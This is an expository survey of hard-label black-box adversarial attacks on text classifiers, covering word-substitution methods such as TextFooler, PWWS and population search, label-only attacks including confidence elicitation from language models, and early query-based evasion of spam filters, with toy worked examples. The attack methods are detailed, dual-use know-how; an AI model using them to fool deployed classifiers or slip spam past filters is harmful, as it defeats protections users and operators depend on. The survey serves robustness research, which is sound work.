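# Hard-label black-box adversarial attacks on text classifiers

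## Text classifiers, word substitution and what an attacker can see

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail or positive and negative reviews. An adversarial attack makes small changes to a text so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category, although a human reader would still put it in the right one. In a hard-label black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the classifier's internals and learns only which category it assigns to each text submitted. Adversarial attacks predate modern language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists among the early cases two papers from 2004 that demonstrated adversarial examples for the simple linear classifiers then used in spam filters.

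### From text to label

A typical classifier gets from text to label in three steps. It first computes one raw number for each category, called a logit; the higher the logit, the more the text looks like that category. It then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1, usually with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Finally, the classifier returns the category with the highest probability, called the label and written $f(x)$ for a text $x$. Here $f$ is the victim model, the classifier under attack. "Confidence scores" usually means the probabilities, though some authors also use the phrase for the logits.

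Two kinds of task dominate the research. In sentiment classification, the labels are "positive" and "negative", and the texts are mostly film or business reviews. Topic classification has more labels, such as the four in the AG's News collection (world, sports, business, and science and technology). Text length varies widely between collections. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked samples in which film-review snippets from the MR collection averaged 20 words, news items 43, and full film reviews from IMDB 215.

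A large language model can also classify text without special training. A user can ask in a prompt whether a review is positive or negative, then read the label from the reply. The model still computes probabilities for the words it might produce next, but the reply contains only text.

A toy classifier, small enough to check by hand, makes the steps concrete. It judges film reviews by adding up a weight for each word, plus a constant (the bias) of −1.0. The text is "a refreshingly honest and funny film". The weights are +1.2 for "refreshingly", +0.5 for "honest" and +0.9 for "funny", and the other words weigh nothing. So the logit for "positive" is

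$$1.2 + 0.5 + 0.9 - 1.0 = 1.6$$

With two categories, a single logit is enough. A logit of 1.6 gives "positive" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.6})$, or 0.83. The label is "positive" when this probability is above 0.5, which happens exactly when the logit is above zero.

Real victim models include neural networks such as BERT, the Google language model that much of this research attacks. In these networks, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so the effects of two changes do not simply add up. The toy classifier is therefore easier to attack by considering one word at a time.

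### Word substitution and its measures

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but words are discrete, so they can't be changed by tiny amounts. Attacks on text classifiers therefore usually use word substitution, in which the attacker replaces some words with near-synonyms and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

Jin and colleagues give the standard definition. An altered text $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

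$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x', x) \geq \epsilon$$

where Sim is some measure of similarity and $\epsilon$ is the lowest value the attacker accepts. They also ask for three things that only people can judge: readers should still assign the original label, the meaning should be the same, and the text should read naturally. None of the three appears in the formula. The similarity measure stands in for them, and how well it does so is in dispute.

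*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) introduces an attack, known as HLBB, that maximises similarity to the original text while keeping the label wrong. Jin and colleagues require only a minimum similarity, so an attack like theirs can stop at the first wrong label, while HLBB goes on querying to improve a text that already fools the model.

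Both attacks draw replacements from a synonym set, the list of words allowed to stand in for a given word. These sets come from word vectors, which are strings of numbers that a program learns from the words surrounding each word in a large body of text. Words with similar surroundings get similar vectors, but antonyms often have similar surroundings too. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in a popular set of vectors, and "west" among the neighbours of "east". An attack that swapped "expensive" for "inexpensive" would flip the label of many reviews, but it would not reveal a flaw in the classifier, because the swap also changes what the review means.

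Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors with the help of dictionaries. It measures the distance between two words as $d = 1 - \cos$, where cos is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and then minimises the sum of three costs:

- a cost for every known pair of antonyms closer together than $d = 1$, which corresponds to a right angle;
- a cost for any distance at all between known synonyms;
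- a cost for pulling apart words that were neighbours in the original vectors, so that the information learned from text survives.

The dictionaries supplied 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. After the adjustment, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Attacks filter by part of speech to exclude words like "afford", which is a verb. Jin and colleagues take the 50 nearest neighbours of a word, drop any whose cosine similarity with it is below 0.7, and keep only those with the same part of speech. Maheshwary and colleagues also take the top 50 and filter by part of speech.

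Even short lists of replacements produce an enormous number of possible texts. If each word in a 20-word review had 50 replacements, there would be $51^{20}$ versions, roughly $10^{34}$. The filters remove many of these, and attacks normally leave words such as "the" unchanged, but most texts still have too many versions to try them all.

Each weighted word in the toy classifier has one replacement: "startlingly" (−0.1) for "refreshingly", "frank" (+0.3) for "honest", and "comical" (+0.1) for "funny". That makes eight versions of the review, counting the original. No single replacement changes the label, but replacing both "refreshingly" and "funny" changes it to "negative". The resulting text, "a startlingly honest and comical film", has a logit of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38.

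Researchers use two numbers to describe how much an altered text differs from its original. The first, the perturbation rate, is the share of words changed, here two out of six, or 33%. Two changed words are 10% of an average MR snippet but less than 1% of an average IMDB review, so perturbation rates are hard to compare between collections whose texts differ in length.

The similarity score is the cosine between two vectors that represent the whole texts:

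$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The vectors usually come from the model released with *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which turns an English text into a list of 512 numbers. Cer and colleagues converted the raw cosine to an angular similarity, $1 - \arccos(\cos(u,v))/\pi$, because this worked better on average in their tests. Papers on attacks use both measures, and the scales differ enough to cause confusion. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) accepts only altered texts with an angular similarity of at least 0.84, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88. A minimum cosine of 0.84 would therefore be a looser limit.

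### What one query returns

A query is one submission of a text to the victim model. The clearest way to sort attacks is by what the attacker can see after each query.

With white-box access, the attacker sees the label, the probabilities, the logits and the model's parameters. The attacker can run the model privately instead of querying it, and can calculate its gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. In the toy classifier, the gradients are just the word weights. With soft-label access, a query returns the confidence scores but the parameters stay hidden. With hard-label access, a query returns only the label. *PivotAttack* (2026) describes this as a setting without gradients, confidence scores or internal states. *Label Forensics* (2025) deals with the same level of access outside attack research, where an investigator who wants to interpret an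 unfamiliar text classifier gets only its labels.

Here is what each attacker learns from submitting the original toy review, and then a version with one word replaced.

| Access | "a refreshingly honest and funny film" | "a startlingly honest and funny film" |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | positive; probability 0.83; logit 1.6; all weights and the bias | positive; probability 0.57; logit 0.3; all weights and the bias |
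| Soft-label | positive 0.83, negative 0.17 | positive 0.57, negative 0.43 |
| Hard-label | positive | positive |

The replacement has moved the review most of the way to the wrong label. A soft-label attacker can see the drop in the correct label's probability and use such drops to decide which words to change. A hard-label attacker receives the same label before and after the replacement, so it cannot tell whether "startlingly" had any effect.

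Some classifiers reveal more than the top label but less than the probability of every label. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), a paper on image classifiers, describes services that return scores for only the top few categories, which do not add up to 1, and services that return a ranked list of labels without scores. These distinctions matter when there are four topics or a thousand kinds of object, but some of them vanish when there are only two labels. The probability of the top label then determines the probability of the other, and a ranked list of both labels adds nothing to the top label.

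Ilyas and colleagues also measured how many more queries an attack needs when the classifier returns less information. They attacked one image classifier at three levels of access, each time trying to force a particular wrong label. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the probabilities, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million with the top label alone. Removing the top label's probability therefore multiplied the number of queries by more than fifty. The label-only figure is based on 100 images rather than 1,000, and the ratio may not carry over to text, where the attacker searches over words instead of pixel values.

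Transfer attacks do not fit on this scale, because they may need no queries. The attacker trains or obtains a surrogate model, attacks it with full white-box access, and submits the resulting text to the victim model, hoping it will be misclassified in the same way. Some attackers query the victim to label training data for the surrogate; NIST notes that others build the surrogate without querying the victim. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that transfer attacks need information about the victim's training data. Maheshwary and colleagues object to the resources needed to train a surrogate and to the assumption that examples will transfer between different kinds of model.

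### One name for different kinds of access

Researchers use different names for the same settings, and "black-box" causes the most confusion. Jin and colleagues use it for an attacker who does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training data but does receive its confidence scores. Formento and colleagues call an attacker who receives scores gray-box, and reserve "black-box" for one who sees only the output prediction. The broader usage continues in *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which divides black-box attacks on text into soft-label and hard-label ones.

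| Source | If a query returns scores | If a query returns only the label |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | black-box | no separate name |
| Ilyas and colleagues | black-box | label-only, a restricted form of black-box |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | score-based, within black-box | decision-based or hard-label, within black-box |
| NIST | score-based, within black-box | decision-based, within black-box |
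| Guo and colleagues | soft-label, within black-box | hard-label, within black-box |
| Formento and colleagues | soft-label, within gray-box | hard-label, within black-box |

As NIST uses the term, "gray-box" also doesn't indicate whether a query returns scores. It means that the attacker has partial knowledge of how the model was made, for instance knowing the architecture but not the parameters. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues objected that another popular term, "oracle", did not convey what information an attack used. They preferred names such as "score-based" and "decision-based", which do convey this.

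Two "black-box" success rates may therefore come from attackers with very different advantages. The terms "soft-label" and "hard-label" avoid this problem because they specify what a query returns. If a paper uses neither term, readers can look in its method section for what the attacker receives.

### The rest of the threat model

A threat model is the set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Access is only one part of it, so two hard-label attacks can differ in their other assumptions. A fair comparison requires those to match too.

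One way attacks differ is in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label. The two are equivalent for a sentiment classifier with only two labels. For a topic classifier, getting a sports story labeled as anything else is easier than getting it labeled as business.

Attackers may also be limited by a query budget. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines it as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure. The budget is independent of how much of the classifier's output the attacker sees, so an attacker may get full scores but only a hundred queries, or only labels but a million queries. One reason for a limit is cost. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-screening service that charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries beyond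 the first 2,500, which put a million-query attack at about $2,400. Guo and colleagues, who include the budget in their definition of the task, add that sending many nearly identical texts may expose the attacker.

Attacks also differ in the changes they allow. Some misspell words, delete them or insert whole phrases. Word-substitution attacks do none of these, but they set different limits on how many words they can replace. HLBB begins by changing at most 30% of the words, while Formento and colleagues change at most five words per text, regardless of its length.

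Attacks on language models require an assumption that attacks on older classifiers did not, about who controls the prompt. Suppose a shop runs customer reviews through a language model with a fixed prompt and records one label for each. An attacker who writes a review controls only its text, while someone typing into a chat window also controls the instructions and can ask for more than a label. Formento and colleagues rely on this freedom to ask the model first for several guesses at the label, and then for its confidence in each, on a scale from "Highest" to "Lowest". They describe their attack as hard-label and black-box because it uses no logits or probabilities from inside the model, but it would not work against the shop unless the shop's system also displayed a confidence.

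## Attacks guided by a model's confidence scores

Before researchers took up label-only attacks on text, they spent about three years on attacks that measure how far each change moves a classifier towards a wrong label. White-box attacks calculated this from gradients. From 2018, other attacks estimated it from the confidence scores the classifier returned for each query.

### From gradients to score differences

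Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked classifiers that read text one character at a time. An attacker could find the most damaging single change by trying every character at every position, but this would mean running the classifier once for each option. HotFlip needs only two passes. A forward pass computes the classifier's output, and a backward pass computes the gradient of the loss $J$, a number that rises as the output gets worse. The estimated effect of replacing character $a$ with character $b$ at some position is then

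$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

where $x^{(a)}$ and $x^{(b)}$ are the parts of the input that record whether the character there is $a$ or $b$. HotFlip combines several changes by beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising altered texts at each step and extends each of them. It fooled a news classifier on 98% of test articles.

The method also works on whole words, but much less well. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed one or two replacements per text and required each new word to have a similar vector to the original and the same part of speech. They found adversarial examples for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly.

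For the toy review from the previous section, "a refreshingly honest and funny film", the word weights alone show that replacing "refreshingly" with "startlingly" would lower the logit by 1.3.

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that doesn't need the model's weights, in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018). It replaces a word with an "unknown" token and measures how far the classifier's score falls, using that drop in place of the derivative. It then misspells the words that caused the largest drops, for instance turning "Artist" into "Artsit", so that the classifier no longer recognises them. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) had already described a similar way to interpret neural networks, by erasing words or parts of a network's internal representation and measuring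 how its decisions change.

### TextFooler

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the same idea to choose words for substitution. It first deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier with what remains. Let $y$ be the correct label, $p_y(x)$ the probability that the classifier gives it, and $x_{\setminus i}$ the text without its $i$-th word. The importance of that word is

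$$I_i = \begin{cases} p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i}) & \text{if } f(x_{\setminus i}) = y \\[4pt] \big(p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i})\big) + \big(p_{y'}(x_{\setminus i}) - p_{y'}(x)\big) & \text{if } f(x_{\setminus i}) = y' \neq y \end{cases}$$

Deleting a word usually leaves the predicted label unchanged, and the word's importance is then the drop in the correct label's probability. If the deletion changes the label to $y'$, the formula adds the increase in the probability of $y'$, so these words rank higher.

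In the toy review, no single deletion changes the label:

| Word deleted | Logit | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.6 | 0.83 | |
| refreshingly | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| funny | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| honest | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

TextFooler then drops common function words such as "the" from the ranking and works down the rest. For each word, it discards any synonym in the set that would make the sentence-encoder similarity too low, then queries the classifier with each remaining synonym in place. If any produce a wrong label, TextFooler picks the one that gives the highest similarity to the original text and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers the correct label's probability the most, if any do, and moves to the next word. This search is greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never revisits earlier choices.

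For the toy review, TextFooler starts with "refreshingly". Replacing it with "startlingly" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.83 to 0.57, so TextFooler keeps the change. It then replaces "funny" with "comical", which lowers the probability to 0.38 and changes the label to "negative", so the attack ends before it reaches "honest". The attack uses nine queries: one for the original text, six for deletions and two for replacements. In practice, words often have many more candidate replacements, and each one requires a query.

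Jin and colleagues describe a similarity check that compares each candidate text with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the current altered version, so it is unclear which comparison they intended. With the pseudocode's method, a series of small changes could each pass the check and still leave the final text less similar to the original than the threshold requires.

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each collection. They reported after-attack accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy once every text has been attacked. These are their results for BERT:

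| Collection | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Similarity score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |

The attack needs roughly five to eight queries per word of text. Classifier accuracy stayed highest on the fake-news collection because the attack could easily make real articles look fake to the classifier, but the reverse was much harder.

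The low similarity scores on MR and AG's News suggest that some of the altered texts differed considerably from the originals. Without the similarity check, BERT's accuracy on MR fell further, to 6.2%, but the average similarity score also fell, from 0.65 to 0.58. In one example, the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the check and with "mise" when it did not.

Jin and colleagues also tested how much the ranking contributes by choosing words at random, while keeping the substitution step and the share of words changed the same. BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG's News. They concluded that the attack is ineffective without the ranking.

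Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) got a very different result in *Searching for a Search Method*. With synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, their version of deletion ranking fooled BERT on 17.0% of MR snippets, and random order did so on 17.6%. The results probably differ because Yoo and colleagues let the random version try every word, while Jin and colleagues limited it to a fixed share of the words. If so, ranking mainly helps an attack succeed with few changes.

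Ranking made more difference when texts were longer and there were more replacements to choose from. On Yelp reviews, with replacements from HowNet, a dictionary that labels words with basic units of meaning, attacks succeeded on 91.9% of texts with deletion ranking and 72.3% with random order. But even the random version used scores to choose each replacement, so these experiments don't measure how well an attack would work without scores.

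### Other ways to rank words

Ranking the words of a long document by deleting each in turn takes many queries. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number by starting with whole sentences. The attack submits each sentence on its own, discards those whose label differs from the document's, and sorts the rest by confidence. It then ranks words by deletion, one sentence at a time. It misspells each chosen word, splits it with a space, or replaces it with a near neighbour, whichever lowers the score most.

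They tested the attack on commercial sentiment services, which returned confidence values along with labels. On IMDB reviews, it succeeded every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's services and 70.1% of the time against Google's. Against Amazon's service, it changed just 1.2% of the words.

Deletion has another weakness, which is that it measures how much the classifier depends on a word but not whether any synonym would do damage. In the toy review, deleting "honest" lowers the probability by 0.08, but replacing it with "frank" lowers it by only 0.03. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took both effects into account. Their attack, PWWS, first finds the most damaging synonym for every word and then ranks the words by

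$$H_i = \mathrm{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the drop in the correct label's probability when an "unknown" token replaces word $i$, and $\Delta P_i$ is the drop when the word's best synonym replaces it. Two $S$ values for the same text can differ by at most 1, so the softmax gives no word more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. A large difference in $\Delta P$ can outweigh this difference in weight.

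PWWS has to try every synonym of every word before it makes any change. Yoo and colleagues found that this helped in some settings. On MR with HowNet replacements, the PWWS ranking fooled BERT on 73.6% of texts, compared with 53.6% for deletion ranking, but it took 205 queries per text instead of 59. With synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, the success rates differed by only four percentage points.

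*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) changed the source of the replacement words. The attack ranks the words in a text by replacing each one with a mask token and measuring how far the correct label's logit falls. A separate copy of BERT then suggests replacements that fit the context. BERT often suggests antonyms too, so for sentiment classification the attack filters them out with a dictionary. On Yelp it lowered accuracy to 5.1% with 273 queries per text, while TextFooler, in the same comparison, lowered it to 6.6% with 743. BERT-ATTACK still depends on scores as much as the earlier attacks do; Li and colleagues call the logit "the only supervision we can get".

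### Population search

A greedy search commits to each replacement as it goes, so it can miss combinations that work well together. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, avoided this with a genetic algorithm, which improves a whole population of altered texts at once. It works as follows:

1. Make 60 copies of the text and replace one word in each. The algorithm picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. Among the neighbours that fit the context, it uses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.
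2. Give each copy a fitness, which is the classifier's probability for the wrong label. If the fittest copy already gets that label, stop.
3. Otherwise, carry the fittest copy over to the next generation. Fill the other places with children of two parents, choosing fitter copies as parents more often. A child takes each of its words at random from one parent or the other, and then gets one further replacement.
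4. Repeat for up to 20 generations.

In the toy example, the copy with "startlingly" has a fitness of 0.43, the one with "comical" 0.31 and the one with "frank" 0.20, so the first two are the most likely to be chosen as parents. The classifier mislabels a child that inherits both of their replacements.

Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to attack a recurrent network on IMDB reviews, changing at most 20% of the words. The algorithm succeeded on 97% of texts, while a greedy version with the same replacement step but no population succeeded on 52%. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of attacks on language models, includes the algorithm and labels it black-box, even though its fitness measure depends on the model's confidence scores.

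*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi et al., 2019) uses particle swarm optimisation. Each of the 60 particles is an altered version of the text, and the search scores it by the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. At every step, a particle can take words from its own best version so far or from the best version any particle has found. Particles gradually rely more on the swarm's best version, so they explore separately at first and gather around the best solution later. Random word replacements keep some variety in the swarm.

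Zang and colleagues compared three search methods against BERT on short film reviews, using the same WordNet synonyms for each. Particle swarm optimization succeeded on 80.9% of texts, a genetic algorithm on 78.4% and a greedy search on 64.6%. Their full attack, which combined the swarm search with replacements from HowNet, reached 91.2%, but HowNet supplied about 11 replacements per word, compared with about three from WordNet.

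That difference points to a common problem with comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat the genetic algorithm, with 99.7% success against 97.0% on IMDB. Yoo and colleagues objected that the two attacks filtered their replacements differently, and so were not searching the same set of texts. They ran the search methods again with identical replacements and filters. These are their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with no limit on queries:

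| Search method | Success, counter-fitted synonyms | Queries | Success, HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, deletion ranking | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Beam search, 8 texts kept | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

On these reviews, the choice of replacements and filters mattered far more than the search method. The search method mattered more on MR with HowNet than it did on these reviews, with the swarm succeeding on 82.4% of texts and deletion ranking on 53.6%.

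The extra queries would make attacking a paid service expensive. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimated that 1,000 queries to Google's text service cost $0.50 to $1. At that rate, a 20,000-query search would cost $10 to $20 per review.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that simple rules for picking near neighbours, which don't query the classifier while choosing, had substantial success with about a tenth of the queries. They considered the standard benchmarks too easy and the limits on replacements too strict for meaningful research on search methods. Work on population search has continued, most recently with a genetic algorithm in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

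### The same attacks without scores

Here is what the toy classifier returns for each single replacement, with and without scores:

| Replacement | With scores | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| refreshingly → startlingly | positive, 0.57 | positive |
| funny → comical | positive, 0.69 | positive |
| honest → frank | positive, 0.80 | positive |

A soft-label attacker can tell from the confidence scores that "startlingly" is the best word to attack first, but a hard-label attacker gets the same label all three times and can't tell which word matters most.

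Deletion fails in the same way. If the attacker assigns probability 1 to the returned label and 0 to every other label, TextFooler's formula gives a word an importance of 2 if deleting it changes the label and 0 otherwise. All three words in the toy review get 0. *LimeAttack* (2023), which proposes a label-only attack, calls the deletion method "useless" in this setting.

TextFooler's substitution step also relies on confidence scores. Without them, the attack can still detect when a synonym changes the label, but if none does, it has no basis for choosing which one to keep.

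A genetic algorithm whose fitness depends on scores does no better when the attacker sees only labels, as Maheshwary and colleagues pointed out. Every text in the population has a fitness of zero until one gets the wrong label, which ends the search, so the algorithm can only choose parents at random.

Random search does sometimes succeed. Ren and colleagues included a baseline that replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, which requires no scores. Their results for a convolutional network on IMDB, which started at 86.6% accuracy, give a rough idea of what the scores are worth:

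| Method | Uses scores to choose | After-attack accuracy | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | nothing | 45.4% | 22.0% |
| Words in text order, best synonym | synonyms | 10.0% | 15.1% |
| PWWS | synonyms and word order | 5.5% | 3.8% |

Replacing words with random synonyms lowered accuracy by about 41 percentage points, and using scores to choose the synonyms lowered it by another 35. Also using scores to rank the words lowered accuracy only slightly further, but it cut the number of replacements by about three quarters. Without scores, an attacker succeeds less often and alters texts more heavily.

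Deleting words in pairs can still show which ones matter. Deleting "refreshingly" with either of the other two weighted words makes the toy review "negative", but deleting "honest" and "funny" together does not. Three queries, one for each pair, are enough to single out "refreshingly". But a 215-word review has 23,005 pairs of words to test. *TextDecepter* (2020), an early label-only attack, applies the idea to sentences, which are far fewer, and tests them in groups when one alone does not change the label.

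An attacker with many texts to alter can also use what it learns from some texts to attack others. Li and Yang trained a simple model on past queries to predict which words are likely to appear in successful attacks, using only whether each query had changed the label. When TextFooler ranked words with this model instead of by deleting them, it needed 430 queries per IMDB review rather than 1,134. Their attack still used confidence scores to rank words at first and to choose synonyms throughout.

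Later attacks get around the lack of scores in two ways. Some start with a heavily altered text that already has the wrong label and work back towards the original, so that every query can give a useful yes or no. Others use a substitute for the scores. Formento and colleagues, for example, still rank words by deleting them, but measure the change in the confidence that a language model states in its reply.

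## Closed models and the case for label-only attacks

Attacking a classifier without its confidence scores is harder, but researchers usually justify the restriction as more realistic. *Text Hoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) describes a field that has moved steadily closer to real conditions, from attacks that use gradients to those that use scores, and then to those that use only labels. It calls score-based attacks unrealistic because companies offer their models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's program send in a text and get back a result. It says that "users have no access to both parameter gradients and probability distributions" through these interfaces.

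Ye and colleagues offer no evidence for this, but later papers cite them for it. *LimeAttack* describes scores and gradients as "unavailable in the real world". Formento and colleagues extend the point to closed-source language models, where "no information about the model is available apart from the generated output". *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the slightly more careful claim that "most real APIs do not allow users to access the confidence scores".

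The case for label-only attacks holds only if deployed classifiers are closed, so that attackers can't run them privately, and their interfaces return no scores. Attackers must also be able to send the hundreds or thousands of queries that a label-only search often takes, and they must want changes that readers would not notice, since these attacks replace words with synonyms.

### Label-only attacks on spam filters

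The sequence Ye and colleagues describe fits attacks on neural networks, but people attacking spam filters had to work without scores much earlier. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts two attacks he had presented in 2004. Their target was POPFile, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam and of legitimate mail. Both attacks added random words to a short spam message. Without feedback from the filter, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

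In the other attack, each message contained a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 messages to one user and trained a second filter on the random words in the messages that arrived. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam message through. In current terms, he had trained a surrogate model on hard labels. He considered the attack impractical and noted that users could stop it by turning off remote images.

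Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Their classifier $c$ returns 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The attacker starts with one message of each kind and can ask for $c(x)$ for any other message $x$, but learns nothing else. In their example, a spammer sends messages to a test account behind the filter and sees which ones it blocks. A cost function $a(x)$ measures how much less useful $x$ is to the spammer than the ideal sales pitch, for instance by counting the words that differ. The attacker's task is then

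$$\min_x \; a(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x) = 0$$

HLBB, the 2020 attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, solves a problem of the same form but maximises similarity instead of minimising cost. It was at most the first hard-label attack to use synonyms against neural networks, though Liu and colleagues call it the first hard-label attack on text.

Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* also describes a way to learn about individual words from labels. Changing one word in an obvious spam message will not alter its label, so the attacker learns nothing from the query, but the same change can alter the label of a message that is only just spam. The attack therefore starts with a legitimate message, removes its words one at a time, and then adds words from the spam message until the label changes.

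Suppose a filter adds up word weights and labels a message spam if the total is above 2.0. The legitimate message is "lunch meeting tomorrow" and the spam message is "cheap pills discount". The weights, which the attacker can't see, are −0.8 for "lunch", −1.8 for "meeting", 0 for "tomorrow", +0.9 for "cheap", +1.5 for "pills" and +0.7 for "discount".

| Query | Message | Hidden total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
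| 1 | meeting tomorrow | −1.8 | legitimate |
| 2 | tomorrow | 0 | legitimate |
| 3 | (empty) | 0 | legitimate |
| 4 | cheap | 0.9 | legitimate |
| 5 | cheap pills | 2.4 | spam |
| 6 | cheap pills agenda | 1.8 | legitimate |
| 7 | cheap pills hello | 2.3 | spam |
| 8 | cheap pills meeting | 0.6 | legitimate |

After five queries, the attacker has a message just over the threshold. The attacker adds other words to it and learns that "agenda" (−0.6) and "meeting" make a message look legitimate. "Hello" (−0.1) does too, but its effect is too small to detect here.

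The attacker can even use labels alone to work out which good words are strongest. Adding a spammy word such as "winner" (+1.2) to "cheap pills" raises the total to 3.6. Adding "agenda" as well leaves the message as spam, at 3.0, but adding "meeting" instead makes it legitimate, at 1.8. The attacker sees only the two different labels, but they are enough to show that "meeting" is the stronger word.

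Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had marked as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, the most popular type at the time, and the other a maximum entropy filter, which is a form of logistic regression. These are the numbers of words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through:

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes: words | Queries | Maximum entropy: words | Queries |
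|---|---|---|---|---|
| From public texts, without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter made fewer errors on ordinary mail, but it was easier to fool once the attacker could query it. It gave some words very large weights, and the attacker found those words through queries.

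The attack in *Adversarial Learning* tries to get a particular spam message past a filter with as few changes as possible. It starts from a legitimate message, which already passes, and treats every difference from the spam message as a change. It undoes changes one at a time as long as the message still passes, and also tries to replace two changes with one new one. Later attacks on neural networks use the same undoing step, known as back-substitution.

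Lowd and Meek proved that when neither step can improve the message, it contains at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a message with fewer than half as many changes could pass, at least one of its changes would have to shift the classifier's score more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, and the attack would already have replaced those two with it. The proof holds only for classifiers that add up word weights, not for models like BERT.

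In practice, more than half of the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum. But with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run took 261,000 queries against the naive Bayes filter and 119,000 against the maximum entropy filter. Limiting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few more changes. In 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy, the attack could not start because swapping words in the body of the message did not change its label.

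### How closed are deployed classifiers?

The easiest of the four assumptions to accept is that attackers can't see inside deployed classifiers. Liu and colleagues point out that most developers don't release all the details of their models and training data. But an attacker may be able to guess a good deal about a model without seeing inside it.

Spam filters are again an early example. Naive Bayes is a published method, and several filters that used it, such as SpamBayes, were open source, but the attacker lacked the word weights, which depend on the mail used for training. Graham-Cumming quotes the programmer Paul Graham's 2002 argument that the most innocent words in someone's mail include the names of friends and terms from work, which spammers have no way of knowing.

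For the attack without feedback in the table above, Lowd and Meek looked for words that were common in public collections of English text but rare in a public spam archive. They note that the same calculation on the filter's own training data would recover the naive Bayes weights exactly. With public data, it gave an approximation good enough to get half of the blocked spam through. However, they trained their filters on mail from many users, so the experiment doesn't refute Graham's argument about filters that learn from one person's mail.

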